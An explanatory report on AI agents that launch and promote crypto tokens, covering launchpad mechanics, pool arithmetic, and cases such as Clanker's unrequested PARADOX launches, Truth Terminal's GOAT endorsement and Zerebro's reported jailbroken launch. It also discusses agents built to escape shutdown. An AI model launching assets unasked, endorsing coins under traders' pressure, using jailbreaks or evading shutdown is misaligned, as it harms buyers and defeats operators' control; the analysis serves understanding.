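# AI agents that issue and promote their own crypto tokens

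## What is an agent-issued token?

An agent-issued token is a cryptocurrency token that an AI agent has created, or has adopted and promoted as its own. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as posting on social media or sending a payment, rather than only answering questions. Such tokens have drawn buyers since the autumn of 2024. The term is loose, though, and some coins carry the name of an agent that had no part in them.

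That looseness makes the market hard to size. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a 2025 survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues that has since been updated, counted 979 tokens from projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. On 1 September 2026 those tokens had a combined market capitalisation (the latest price of each multiplied by the number in existence) of $16.03 billion. But about three quarters of the value the survey could classify belongs to infrastructure projects. These supply things like computing power, and no agent issued their tokens. The survey also left out 216 coins, worth $497 million, that its data source listed only as AI meme coins, and these may well include some of the tokens closest to the subject of this report.

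### Blockchains, tokens and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger that is stored in full on many computers. Once the computers agree on a new entry by a fixed procedure, nobody can erase or change it. Anyone can read the ledger, but it identifies people only by long codes called addresses, not by name.

A token is a tradable unit of value recorded on a blockchain. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a release by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, defines a crypto asset very broadly, as "any digital representation of value" on a cryptographically secured ledger. A token can meet this definition without having any use. Some tokens are a blockchain's own currency, like SOL on the Solana network. Anyone can add other tokens to a blockchain for very little money, under any name, including one already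 in use.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It can hold its own balance and pay out automatically when a user calls one of its functions. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) stress that usually nobody, including its creator, can alter such a program once it is deployed. On Ethereum and the networks built on top of it, a token is a smart contract that records how much each holder owns.

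A wallet stores keys rather than tokens. Its private key is a secret code that authorises transactions, and its public key lets other people send tokens to it. SEC staff compare the private key to a password and the public key to an email address in *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*. Unlike a password, a private key can't be reset. Anyone who has a copy can spend what the wallet controls, and an owner who loses the last copy loses the tokens permanently.

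Many agent tokens are meme coins, which take their theme from an internet joke, a character or a piece of news. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, published in February 2025, compares these coins to collectibles. Demand and speculation set their price, and they give their owners no right to the income, profits or assets of any business.

### Why agents use crypto

ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building agents, shows how an agent can work. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes its cycle. When a message arrives, one set of components adds facts to the language model's prompt, such as a wallet balance, current prices and earlier conversation. The model then picks an action from a list, such as swapping one token for another. Afterwards, another set of components updates the agent's stored memory. The ability to trade comes from optional plug-ins, so an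 ElizaOS agent can normally use money only in the ways somebody has equipped it to.

Many projects that call themselves agents do less than that. Of ten investment projects that Yu and colleagues examined closely, three actively traded with pooled money, two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

Banks are awkward for an agent that handles money. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and they can freeze an account or stop a payment. Software has no identity papers, so an agent that pays through a bank is in practice using somebody else's account. A blockchain doesn't require identification, so a program can generate a pair of keys in moments and receive money immediately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the freedom to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features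 of crypto that matter for AI.

Issuing a token doesn't require anyone's approval either. The crypto exchange Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a set of tools that lets an agent manage a wallet and deploy smart contracts. ElizaOS has a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent, advertised for tasks such as deploying meme tokens and running viral campaigns to promote them. Other services, known as launchpads, create a token on request, set its opening price by a formula and charge a fee.

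Unlike a bank, a blockchain lets an agent open an account and offer the public something to buy before anyone has asked who is behind it. But crypto's advantage is narrower than it may look. An agent does not need a blockchain just to pay for things, because payment companies such as Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have built products that let agents buy on a customer's behalf. Marino and Juels note that identity checks tend to reappear where people exchange crypto for ordinary money. Some issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds.

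### The agent, its operator and the holders

An agent's operator is the person or company that deploys it, writes its instructions and arranges the servers it runs on. The operator can normally switch the agent off. Holders are the people who own the token, usually because they hope its price will rise. They can sell whenever they find a buyer, but they usually cannot stop the agent, and owning the token does not give them the keys to the agent's wallet.

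Who holds those keys varies, which matters because possession of the private key is all that a blockchain checks. An operator may keep the key and approve each payment by hand. Or the operator may store it on a server where the agent's software can use it. The agent can then pay without the operator's approval, but anyone who administers the server can usually get the key too. There are also arrangements in between. Shen and colleagues describe a recent change to Ethereum that lets an account temporarily take on the code of a smart contract. This allows an agent to act under limited authority, which the owner can revoke, without needing the key itself.

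Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement is in force. A blockchain shows that a valid key signed a transaction, but not whether software or a person used the key. Yu and colleagues could follow every trade by four projects with public wallet addresses, but could not establish whether the agent had made each trade or a person had signed it by hand. So when an operator announces that "the agent bought" something, outsiders can use the public ledger to confirm the purchase, but not that the agent made it.

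### Four things that pass for an agent's token

In the simplest case, people name a token after an agent that has no part in it. This happened with Clawdbot, an open-source digital assistant since renamed OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger built it to work through its user's messaging apps, as Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. When the project changed its name in January 2026, scammers seized its old accounts on X and GitHub. The security firm Tenable reported that they used the accounts to promote fake CLAWD tokens to more than 60,000 followers.

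In other cases an agent endorses a token that strangers made. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, promoted a meme coin called GOAT, which helped push the value of the GOAT in its wallet above $1 million. Neither the agent nor its operator launched GOAT, but endorsements are easy to mistake for launches, and Yu and colleagues list Truth Terminal among the projects that raised capital through public token launches. The difference affects where the money goes. A buyer of an endorsed coin pays whoever is selling it, and the agent gains only to the extent that it holds some of the coin or receives a gift.

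An operator can also issue a token to fund an agent, as the people behind ai16z did in October 2024 for a trading agent. Buyers of such a token can identify the team responsible for it and have some reason to think their money will pay for something.

In the last case, the one "agent-issued" most naturally suggests, the agent itself creates the token. The standard example is Luminous (LUM), which two agents created. One was Aethernet, a conversational agent that a user known as Martin had set up on the social network Farcaster for an online community. The other was Clanker, whose only job was to turn requests posted on Farcaster into tokens on Base, a network built on Ethereum.

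The fullest account of what happened is *Sorry, I set off the AI agents* by ting, a Farcaster user who took part and owned small amounts of two of the tokens. On 8 November 2024, the day Clanker opened, a user called naaate asked Aethernet to think of "a good token name and symbol" and an idea for an image, then deploy the token by tagging Clanker. Aethernet's model produced the name Luminous (LUM) and a description about collaboration between humans and AI. Clanker deployed the token, and people could buy it. According to Haig's *Clanker Gives Rise To AI Memecoin Boom On Base*, LUM's market capitalisation peaked at $56.5 million on 23 November, when it was one of thousands of tokens users had made through Clanker.

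LUM was issued after a person decided that there should be a token and told an AI agent which service to use. The agent supplied the name, symbol and theme. That is a real contribution, because a meme coin consists of little else, but the agent did not make the decision to issue the token. Some of the crypto press treated LUM as a historic first. ChainCatcher's *Behind LUM, it may be an experiment by the Coinbase team itself* presents it as the first token of any economic value that an AI had created independently, but "independently" is too strong given the person's role.

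Better evidence of agents acting unasked came a few hours later. When ting shared an exchange between the two agents, each began replying to the other's posts, and the thread ran past a hundred replies. In that thread, Aethernet posted a message that led Clanker to deploy a token called PARADOX. Twelve more followed in under half an hour, with names such as WISDOM, KOANS and ESSENCE. No person had requested any of them, and Martin learned of the launches only afterwards. People had to shut Clanker down to end the loop.

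Even so, people played a part. A person's post had set off the exchange, and Clanker's makers had built it to turn messages into tokens, with no check strict enough to stop another agent from triggering a launch. Aethernet ran on a model from the AI company Anthropic and had no lasting memory of earlier conversations, only the background that Martin supplied. Nothing in the account suggests a plan to make money. It looks more like two automatic reply systems responding to each other, one of which could issue financial assets. Whether this counts as the agents' own conduct depends on whether one asks who wanted the tokens, which may have been nobody, or who had made it possible for a conversation to create them.

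### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this among misconceptions about crypto and AI, and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning rather than merely following a fixed program. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous when outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. Allen and colleagues call the first property intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy.

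A simple smart contract has no intelligence, yet it can run for years without anyone being able to stop it. Most present-day agents can interpret a situation and choose what to do, but they run on servers that an administrator can turn off. Giving an agent a wallet doesn't make its model more intelligent or its servers harder to shut down, but it does let the agent trade and pay without a person approving each step. Ordinary financial systems can offer that automation too, so Allen and colleagues see neutrality as the distinctive contribution of a blockchain. It processes an agent's payments on the same terms as a person's, and those payments are hard for anyone to block.

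Some projects also aim to give agents the other kind of autonomy. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and the Oasis network that lets developers run agents inside protected hardware spread across a decentralised network, which could make it hard for any one administrator to control an agent. Allen and colleagues also discuss "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might build to persist or which might escape and copy themselves. They treat detecting and shutting down such agents as an unsolved problem. Money would help such an agent pay for computing, but its independence would come from where and how it runs, so an agent that has money but runs on its operator's server doesn't have this kind of autonomy.

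An operator can switch off an agent but not the tokens it has already issued. On the night of the PARADOX loop, shutting down Clanker stopped the launches, but the thirteen tokens remained on the blockchain. Within a week, strangers had added five more called PARADOX.

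## How does an agent launch a token and earn money from it?

Clanker could issue thirteen tokens in half an hour because creating a token takes one short message to a service that does the rest. Larger launchpads work much the same way. Pump.fun, on the Solana network, takes coins of every kind, while Virtuals Protocol, on Base, caters to agents. On either one, somebody funds a wallet, and the agent or its operator submits a name and symbol. The launchpad creates the token and sells it along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. If enough money comes in, the token "graduates", meaning the launchpad moves it into a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two assets that anyone can trade against. Meanwhile, the agent posts about the token because there is almost nothing to earn without buyers.

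### The software that sends the request

In ElizaOS, the steps a model can choose from are called Actions, and an agent needs an Action for issuing tokens to launch one. Actions that trade come from optional plugins. Yu and colleagues count more than 90 plugins in the registry, including one that swaps and sends tokens on Solana. Anyone can read the ElizaOS code, but outsiders can't check which plugins a particular agent runs.

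*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes ElizaOS components that score a proposed transaction for risk, using the token's performance and market conditions, and block it if trust falls below a set threshold. This may keep an agent from buying a bad token. It helps little when the agent issues a new token, which has no performance to score yet, and it doesn't protect the people who buy that token.

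In Virtuals' framework, GAME (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities), a planner picks one of several specialised workers, and the worker carries out a sequence of functions, which can include blockchain transactions. An agent promoting a token might have one worker for posts and another for trades. As in ElizaOS, the developer chooses the plugins. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most agents on the platform are basic API integrations, programs that pass requests to an outside service, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level."

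How much a token launch is the agent's own idea depends partly on what its operator asked it to do. Romandini and colleagues classify blockchain agents by whether the user gives them a question, an instruction or a goal. An agent told to launch a coin with a certain name is following an instruction. If the operator only told it to cover its running costs, and it decided to launch a token to do that, the launch would be much more its own idea. Romandini and colleagues describe such goal-directed agents as largely experimental.

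### Funding the wallet and creating the token

Pump.fun charges nothing to create a coin, but a creator who also buys some of it at launch pays a network fee of 0.025 SOL. Ship My Token's *Getting Started*, a guide to an add-on that lets agents launch on pump.fun, puts the network costs of a basic launch at about 0.02 SOL. Another service, ClawPump, removes that cost too. DEXTools' *ClawPump*, a promotional article, argues that with no cost and some chance of revenue, "the expected value is always positive." That is close to true for the issuer, but the calculation leaves out the buyers. An agent (or anyone else) therefore has reason to launch many tokens and see which one catches on.

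Virtuals charges a fee of 100 VIRTUAL, its own token, according to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, so the dollar cost depends on the token's price. CryptoGuide, a crypto information site, lists a peak price of $5.07 in January 2025 and a price of about $0.63 in April 2026. The fee would have been $507 at the peak and about $63 in April 2026.

Pump.fun publishes instructions for AI agents. Its *create-coin* instructions require a wallet address, a name, a symbol, a link to the coin's description and image, and the amount of SOL to spend on a first purchase. The issuer doesn't choose the supply, which is normally one billion tokens. Pump.fun's server assembles the transaction, the wallet signs it, and the coin is on sale once the network accepts the transaction.

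The same instructions tell the agent to ask its user every open question and wait for the answers before doing anything else, so pump.fun expects a person to make the decision. But these instructions are only text for the model to read. The request has no field to show that a person approved it, and an agent whose software can use a private key could fill in the details and sign by itself. Even when a person is involved, they may do little. In Ship My Token's example, the user types "Launch a token called MoonCat", and the agent creates a wallet and proceeds. The agent contributes less here than Aethernet did to Luminous, since the user has already picked the name.

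Virtuals also issues an NFT for each agent, a one-of-a-kind token that serves as the agent's identity on the blockchain and comes with a wallet. Under ERC-6551, the standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT controls that wallet. The wallet may therefore belong in practice to the agent's operator.

### Selling along the bonding curve

A new coin has no money behind it, so pump.fun starts it with "virtual" reserves that exist only on paper. The sample coin record in its instructions lists 30 SOL, which nobody has deposited, and 1.073 billion tokens. The opening price is the SOL divided by the tokens, or about 0.028 SOL per million tokens. Each purchase then adds SOL and removes tokens, keeping the product of the two reserves constant.

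Blockworks' *Pump.fun*, a data page, puts graduation at around 85 SOL. Without fees, a curve that starts from the sample figures reaches graduation with 115 SOL, of which 85 is real, and about 280 million tokens. Buyers then hold about 793 million of the one billion tokens, and the price has risen almost fifteenfold, to 0.41 SOL per million tokens. If the 85 SOL and the remaining 207 million tokens go into the pool, trading there opens at the curve's final price.

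Early buyers do very well on a curve like this if others follow. The first SOL spent buys about 3.5% of the supply, which is worth about 14 SOL at the graduation price. The first 26 SOL buys about half the supply. Pump.fun advertises "no presales, no team allocations", and the issuer does have to buy from the same curve as everyone else, but can buy before anyone else can, in the transaction that creates the coin.

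Other traders compete to buy next. Some run bots, known as snipers, that buy within seconds of a launch. Some issuers also buy through additional wallets, a practice called bundling, which can make one large holding look like many small ones. The Taiwanese news report *打擊迷因幣搶先交易 Pump.fun祭出創世區塊手續費* (方, 2026) gives figures from the analytics firm Bitquery for 8.2 million token launches between October 2025 and October 2026. Bitquery found signs of sniper bots in 28% of the launches. In 21%, wallets linked to the creator traded in the first block, the first batch of transactions after launch.

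In November 2026 pump.fun announced an extra fee on first-block trades, starting on 4 December, that exempts the wallet that created the coin. An agent that buys its own coin openly from that wallet will pay no more than before, while an issuer who spreads purchases over ten wallets will pay the fee on nine of them. Alon Cohen, a co-founder of pump.fun, conceded that the fee might not end such bundling.

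Pump.fun lets issuers switch on an option called Mayhem Mode, in which the platform's own autonomous AI agent buys and sells a new coin during its first 24 hours, according to The Block's *Pump’s new ‘Mayhem Mode’ fails to boost token launches or revenue* (2025). An AI may therefore trade a coin from the first minute even if a person made and promoted it, and there may be no AI trading a coin that carries an agent's name.

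Few coins get past this stage. Kamat (2026), *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, recounts the finding from her July 2026 preprint that 0.198% of those launches, about one in 500, graduated within 24 hours. The figure doesn't include coins that took longer. In Bitquery's data, 79% of nearly 9 million tokens had no trading after their first day, so many had no chance to graduate later.

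On Virtuals, buyers on the standard curve pay in VIRTUAL. Once the curve reaches 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token moves to Uniswap V2, an exchange made up of liquidity pools, and its liquidity is locked for ten years, according to Forkast, a crypto news site. The lock stops the issuer from withdrawing the pool's funds and disappearing, which is a common crypto fraud. The issuer can still sell a large holding into the pool, which can have almost the same effect.

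Virtuals has therefore also tried to slow down the issuers. Under its Unicorn launch model, according to Bankless, one 25% portion of the tokens stays locked for a year after launch and then unlocks gradually over six months, unless the project first reaches a valuation of $160 million. Another 5% of the supply goes to people who have locked up VIRTUAL or are active on the platform. By October 2026, Virtuals also had a second launch route, Occupy, in which a token trades against approved tokenised shares instead of VIRTUAL, according to the crypto education site Coin Bureau.

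### What a large holder can take out of a pool

After graduation, a token trades in a pool that follows the constant-product rule. Both Uniswap V2 and PumpSwap, the exchange that pump.fun runs for its graduated coins, use it:

cash × tokens = constant

The price at any moment is the cash in the pool divided by the tokens in it. A buyer adds cash and takes out tokens, which raises the price. A seller does the opposite.

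Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100 million tokens, out of a total supply of 1 billion. The price is $0.001 per token, and the market capitalisation is $1 million. If the issuer holds 500 million tokens outside the pool, they are worth $500,000 at the quoted price, five times the cash in the pool.

If the issuer sells them all, and we ignore fees, the pool ends up with 600 million tokens. The constant is $100,000 × 100 million, or 10 trillion. Dividing this by 600 million gives $16,667, the amount left in the pool, so the issuer receives about $83,333. The new price is $16,667 ÷ 600 million, or $0.000028, a fall of about 97%. The market capitalisation drops from $1 million to about $28,000.

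Someone who sells S tokens into a pool holding C dollars and T tokens receives C × S ÷ (T + S), which is always less than C, however large S is. A small sale brings in close to the quoted price. For example, one million tokens, worth $1,000 on paper, would fetch $990. But the quoted price is a very poor guide to what the issuer could get for a large holding. When headlines describe an agent as "worth" millions, the figure is usually a large holding multiplied by the price of the last small trade.

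The same arithmetic is a problem for Virtuals' $160 million trigger, because a project can reach that valuation with far less money behind it than the figure suggests. In the example, $100,000 of cash supported a valuation of $1 million. If buyers put in another $100,000, the pool would hold $200,000 and 50 million tokens, the price would be $0.004, and the valuation would reach $4 million.

New buyers' money also increases what the issuer can earn. If the issuer sells the 500 million tokens after the buyers have put in their $100,000, the sale brings in about $182,000 instead of $83,000. The buyers are left with 50 million tokens that cost them $100,000 and would now sell for about $1,500. Selling in smaller pieces over time brings in more only if new buyers keep arriving; otherwise the total is the same.

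### Posting to attract buyers

A meme coin pays its holders no income, so an issuer who wants new buyers has to hold people's attention. A language model is most useful for this part of the business. It can post and reply at any hour for very little money, in a voice that people may enjoy following, and the coin's name and jokes can come directly from the model's conversations.

The agent is also part of what buyers think they are paying for. Yu and colleagues compare agent tokens with classic pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers coordinate purchases through messaging groups, push up the price and sell to latecomers. They find that agent tokens similarly rise steeply and then collapse, leaving late buyers with losses. But agent tokens are inflated by excitement about what AI can do. An agent can feed that excitement just by posting as an AI with plans and a wallet, and nobody needs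 to coordinate purchases.

The operator still has a lot of control over this stage and usually owns the social media account. Followers see only the finished post, so they can't tell whether the agent wrote it unprompted, wrote it after the operator asked for a post about the token, or didn't write it at all.

### Sources of income and who receives them

The largest possible gain usually comes from selling tokens that the issuer acquired at launch, either by buying first on the curve or through a reserved share. Whoever holds the key to the wallet containing those tokens gets the money from selling them. Outsiders can watch for sales if the wallet is known to be the agent's, but operators may also buy tokens for themselves through wallets that nobody has connected to them.

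Trading fees bring in money without any sale of tokens. Pump.fun takes a percentage of each trade and passes part of it to the coin's creator. The creator's part depends on the coin's market capitalisation, as these bands from its fee schedule show:

| Stage and market capitalisation | Total fee | Pump.fun | Creator | Liquidity providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the curve | 1.25% | 0.95% | 0.30% | – |
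| In the pool, up to 420 SOL | 1.25% | 0.93% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| 420 to 1,470 SOL | 1.20% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.20% |
| 2,460 to 3,440 SOL | 1.10% | 0.05% | 0.85% | 0.20% |
| Above 98,000 SOL | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

On trades worth $1 million, a creator would earn $3,000 while the coin is on the curve, $9,500 in the best-paying band and $500 in the top band. Pump.fun designed the scale for small coins. Creators previously got a flat 0.05%, which critics said did little for them, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk*. The fee applies equally to sales and purchases, so a creator earns from a sell-off as well as a rally, which can set the creator's interests against the holders'.

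The launch request lets the issuer enter a creator address separate from the wallet that pays for the launch. Fees from a coin that an agent launched can therefore go to the agent's wallet, the operator's, or that of someone uninvolved in the launch. The creator can also return the fees to traders as cashback. CryptoGuide reports that trades in agent tokens on Virtuals carry a 1% tax, which funds the agents' running costs, such as computing. Even if the operator receives none of this money, it covers bills that the operator would otherwise have to pay.

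An agent can get tokens without launching any, because anyone can send them to a public address. People who hold a coin sometimes send some of it to a popular agent, hoping that it will talk about the coin. Truth Terminal got its GOAT this way. If the coin is nearly worthless, the gift costs the sender little, and one enthusiastic post may raise the value of the sender's remaining coins by many times that cost. Whoever controls the key to the agent's wallet can spend the tokens.

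An agent with an audience can also sell its endorsement. Another project pays for a favourable post, in money or in its own tokens, and sends the payment to whichever address the seller names. If the project pays the agent in tokens, the payment looks just like a gift on the blockchain, since both are transfers from a stranger's wallet. If it pays the operator privately, there may be no public trace, and the operator may not tell the agent that the post is an advertisement.

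Some agents also earn money from ordinary work. ClawPump lets an agent sell services, such as code reviews or research reports, for SOL or the stablecoin USDC. In March 2026 pump.fun introduced Tokenized Agents, a feature that links such revenue to a token, though the agent itself runs outside pump.fun. The creator sets a percentage of the agent's revenue, 50% by default, which pump.fun uses to buy tokens on the market and destroy them. This supports the price, so holders benefit indirectly. The Defiant's *Pumpfun Launches Automated Buyback Tool for AI Agent Tokens* reports that the creator can claim the rest and change the percentage at any time.

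So far the amounts are small. According to platform figures cited by Coin Bureau, agents on Virtuals had completed about 2.28 million jobs by 7 October 2026 and earned about $4.08 million in total revenue, or about $1.80 per job. Nobody has independently audited these figures. Owning an agent's token does not by itself give the holder a share of the business, so token holders have no automatic claim on this revenue.

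## How did Truth Terminal and Zerebro come to promote tokens?

Truth Terminal and Zerebro both became known for promoting a token in October 2024, a few weeks before Clanker opened. An anonymous person made Truth Terminal's coin, and the main source for the claim that Zerebro made its own is a paper by its co-founder, who had a financial interest in the price. Both are still usually described as AIs that created their own coins and promoted them until they were worth a fortune.

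### What Truth Terminal learned from

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built Truth Terminal as an experiment. The fullest reconstruction of events, *Truth Terminal* (2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, starts in March 2024, when Ayrey wrote a script that set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other without end. He published their conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. Some of them fixated on "goatse", a notoriously obscene image from the early web. Ayrey picked these out and, with another copy of Claude, wrote a paper about the "Goatse Gospel" as an example of a religion invented by AI.

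Ayrey then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, so that it takes on their style and subjects. Accounts differ on which texts he used. According to the reconstruction, he used about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations together with his paper. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, reports that he wanted a model of himself, trained on his own chats with Claude, and that a coding mistake filled the data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking version of him.

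Ayrey's remarks fit the second account better. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described the training data as a corruption of his chats and said it was around 500 megabytes. The reconstruction is also questionable on technical points because it identifies the model as Llama 3.1, which Meta released five weeks after Truth Terminal began posting on X on 17 June. On either account, the bot's obsession came from material that Ayrey had written, prompted or selected.

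Truth Terminal did not mention goatse in its first three weeks on X. It started doing so on 8 July, a few hours after a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". The reconstruction likens this to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The facts don't seem to require that explanation, since a model fine-tuned on texts about a subject tends to return to it when a conversation comes close. Researchers who build sleeper agents also insert the trigger on purpose, and nobody suggests that Ayrey did this.

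### How a post reached X

Ayrey's software showed the model a simulated command line that included a command for posting to X. The screen also displayed instructions to keep going back to Twitter and described the posting command as the model's best friend. Because the model was set up to post often, its frequent posting is not evidence either way about whether it wanted an audience.

Descriptions of Truth Terminal's independence seem at first to conflict. In the podcast episode *Truth Terminal*, the investors Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called it an autonomous chatbot. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey said that the bot wrote all its own tweets and that he put no messages into its prompts. Yet he told Agnew that he selected "branches" and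 steered towards the novel ones.

A language model can continue the same text in many different ways, and each continuation is a branch. Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's creator, could generate several branches, choose one, and generate more from there. He could change the result a great deal this way without writing a word himself. For example, if one branch in ten endorses some coin, a single draw has a 10% chance of producing an endorsement, but a person who reads ten branches has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Without a log of the branches Ayrey rejected, outsiders can't tell how much of Truth Terminal's personality came from the model and how much came from his taste.

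### The $50,000 grant and the first talk of a token

Helm reported for The Information that Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen noticed it in the summer of 2024. Ayrey had posted an image of the bot's answer to a question about what it would do with $5 million. On 8 July Andreessen posted "FREE Truth Terminal" and began talking to the bot in public. It told him that it planned to make a film about the "Goatse Singularity" and launch a cryptocurrency.

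Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes some of the bargaining. The bot requested $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin to Ayrey's wallet.

The bot also pitched Andreessen a token launch in which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. This is the best evidence that the model contributed more to the later events than a name, because its output included the idea of a token three months before GOAT existed. It is not strong evidence of a plan, since the conversation was about money and the internet text used to train models contains many proposals to launch coins. Over the following three months, according to the reconstruction, the bot mentioned a planned token, TRUTH, in only one post. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise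 and Fall and Rise Again* notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar.

The pitch led users to "farm" the bot, replying to it often in the hope of qualifying for the token. Their interest was fading by October.

### The night of the GOAT launch

According to the reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus at 10:11 pm on 10 October. At 11:17 pm a crypto enthusiast on X linked the bot to a newly created coin of nearly the same name, with the symbol GOAT. At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and whether it would buy any. Twelve minutes later the bot replied that it endorsed the coin.

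GOAT began on pump.fun at a market capitalisation of about $4,000, the standard opening value for a coin there at the time.

Squiffs describes how early buyers then coaxed the bot into discussing the coin, until it posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" and called the coin a funny meme that had people excited. They could do this without hacking anything or getting round a safeguard, because replies to the bot's posts became part of the text that the model was continuing. If most of that text was about a coin, most of the likely continuations would be too. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and said he would have to rethink how the software handled mentions.

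That complaint somewhat weakens the suspicion that Ayrey had picked out a rare endorsement from many other branches. If every branch promoted a coin, choosing among them could not have changed the subject, but he could still have declined to post. He had also asked the bot about the coin himself, and a model steeped in goatse was unlikely to refuse to endorse a coin named after its own invention. The pressure came from traders, and Ayrey gave permission to publish if Blockworks is right about approval.

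GOAT was worth $19 million on paper when Squiffs wrote. It reached nearly $300 million within about two weeks and had passed $1 billion by 17 November, the date of the reconstruction. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from the bot, since the coin soon had press coverage and a large following of its own. There is clearer evidence of the bot's influence from 21 October, when it briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, and the coin's price rose 30% within hours. But this is only one example, and such moves are common in this market.

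*Truth Terminal*, the LessWrong reconstruction, concludes that AI can manipulate markets and that this happened as a side effect of the bot pursuing its goals. The first claim is too strong for this case. The bot influenced a price, but traders with coins to sell were manipulating it to do so.

### Who controlled the bot's money

The week after the endorsement, Blockworks reported in *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* that the bot's public wallet was worth more than $500,000. The wallet's value later passed $1 million, and news outlets began running headlines about the first AI millionaire. The blockchain analytics company Arkham (2024) described the bot as creating a wallet and replying with its address, and presented it as an active participant in the economy.

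Ayrey told followers in October that he controlled Truth Terminal's wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity. He also disclosed that he owned 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, and said he had not traded any of it. Tech Policy Press calls him the agent's agent because he acted for the bot after consulting it, though nothing in the arrangement obliged him to follow its output.

Ayrey made the disclosure because some followers had concluded that a person was writing the bot's posts after it misspelled "groups" on 20 October. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. The typo was poor evidence of a human writer, because language models imitate the text in front of them, and Ayrey said that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. Whether Ayrey typed the posts was also the less important question, because he could have a large say in them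 without typing them.

Strangers kept sending coins to Truth Terminal's wallet. Months after two models generated the original Backrooms conversations, enthusiasts even searched them for coins to launch and found the outline of one called SCOOP. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* links these events to the change in the wallet's top coin.

### Zerebro's launch, as its co-founder described it

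Zerebro appeared two weeks after GOAT. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Jeffy Yu, 2024) describes it as fine-tuned on what Yu calls "schizophrenic responses" and on conversations scraped from Infinite Backrooms, a source it shared with GOAT. Zerebro stored past exchanges in a searchable database and retrieved the relevant ones when it wrote new posts. Yu cites GOAT as proof that AI-generated stories can have economic effects.

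In his account of the token launch, people gave Zerebro a Solana wallet with a small amount of SOL to cover transaction fees. Zerebro then used the Self-Operating Computer, a framework that lets a model control a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. With "jailbroken" prompts and models, it opened pump.fun's web page, filled in the details of a coin and submitted the transaction. Jailbreaking means getting a model past the restrictions its developer trained into it, so a trained rule against launching coins might not have held here either. Zerebro then promoted the coin on X, Telegram and Warpcast, an app for Farcaster, and the coin's market capitalisation reached $13 million.

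The steps are plausible, since creating a coin on pump.fun takes little more than filling in a short form. But the paper is weak evidence that they happened as described. Yu provides no transaction identifiers, logs or outside verification. He writes that Zerebro specified the coin's total supply and distribution, although pump.fun does not let issuers choose either. The sample code for the memory database would also fail as printed, because it sets up storage for lists of 768 numbers while the embedding model it names produces lists of 1,536. Published samples are often rough sketches, and a working version may have existed, but nobody could use the paper to reconstruct what the software did.

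Yu also had reasons to tell a good story. His paper, dated 29 October, four days after the launch, lists OpenAI's o1 model as his co-author. It ends with plans for financial products built around the Zerebro token, which he expected to increase the token's "market relevance".

### What the launch records add

*Beckwith v. Yu* (2026) lists some of the missing transactions. Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian buyer of the token, filed the complaint in federal court in New York on 9 February 2026 against Yu and his co-founder, Agustín Cortes. Its allegations come from one side, and many are made "on information and belief", but anyone can check the listed transactions on a public blockchain.

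According to the complaint, a wallet created the token on 25 October 2024 and bought 153,285,714 of the one billion tokens in the same transaction. Further purchases brought the founders' share to about 17%. The complaint describes the cost as effectively zero, but it can be calculated more exactly from the pump.fun curve, whose constant product is 30 SOL × 1,073 million tokens, or 32,190.

After the purchase, 919.7 million tokens remain on the curve, so the SOL side must hold 32,190 ÷ 919.7 = 35 SOL. The buyer therefore paid 5 SOL before fees, less than $1,000 at the time, for 15% of the supply. At the $13 million valuation in Yu's paper, a 17% holding would have had an unrealized value of about $2.2 million.

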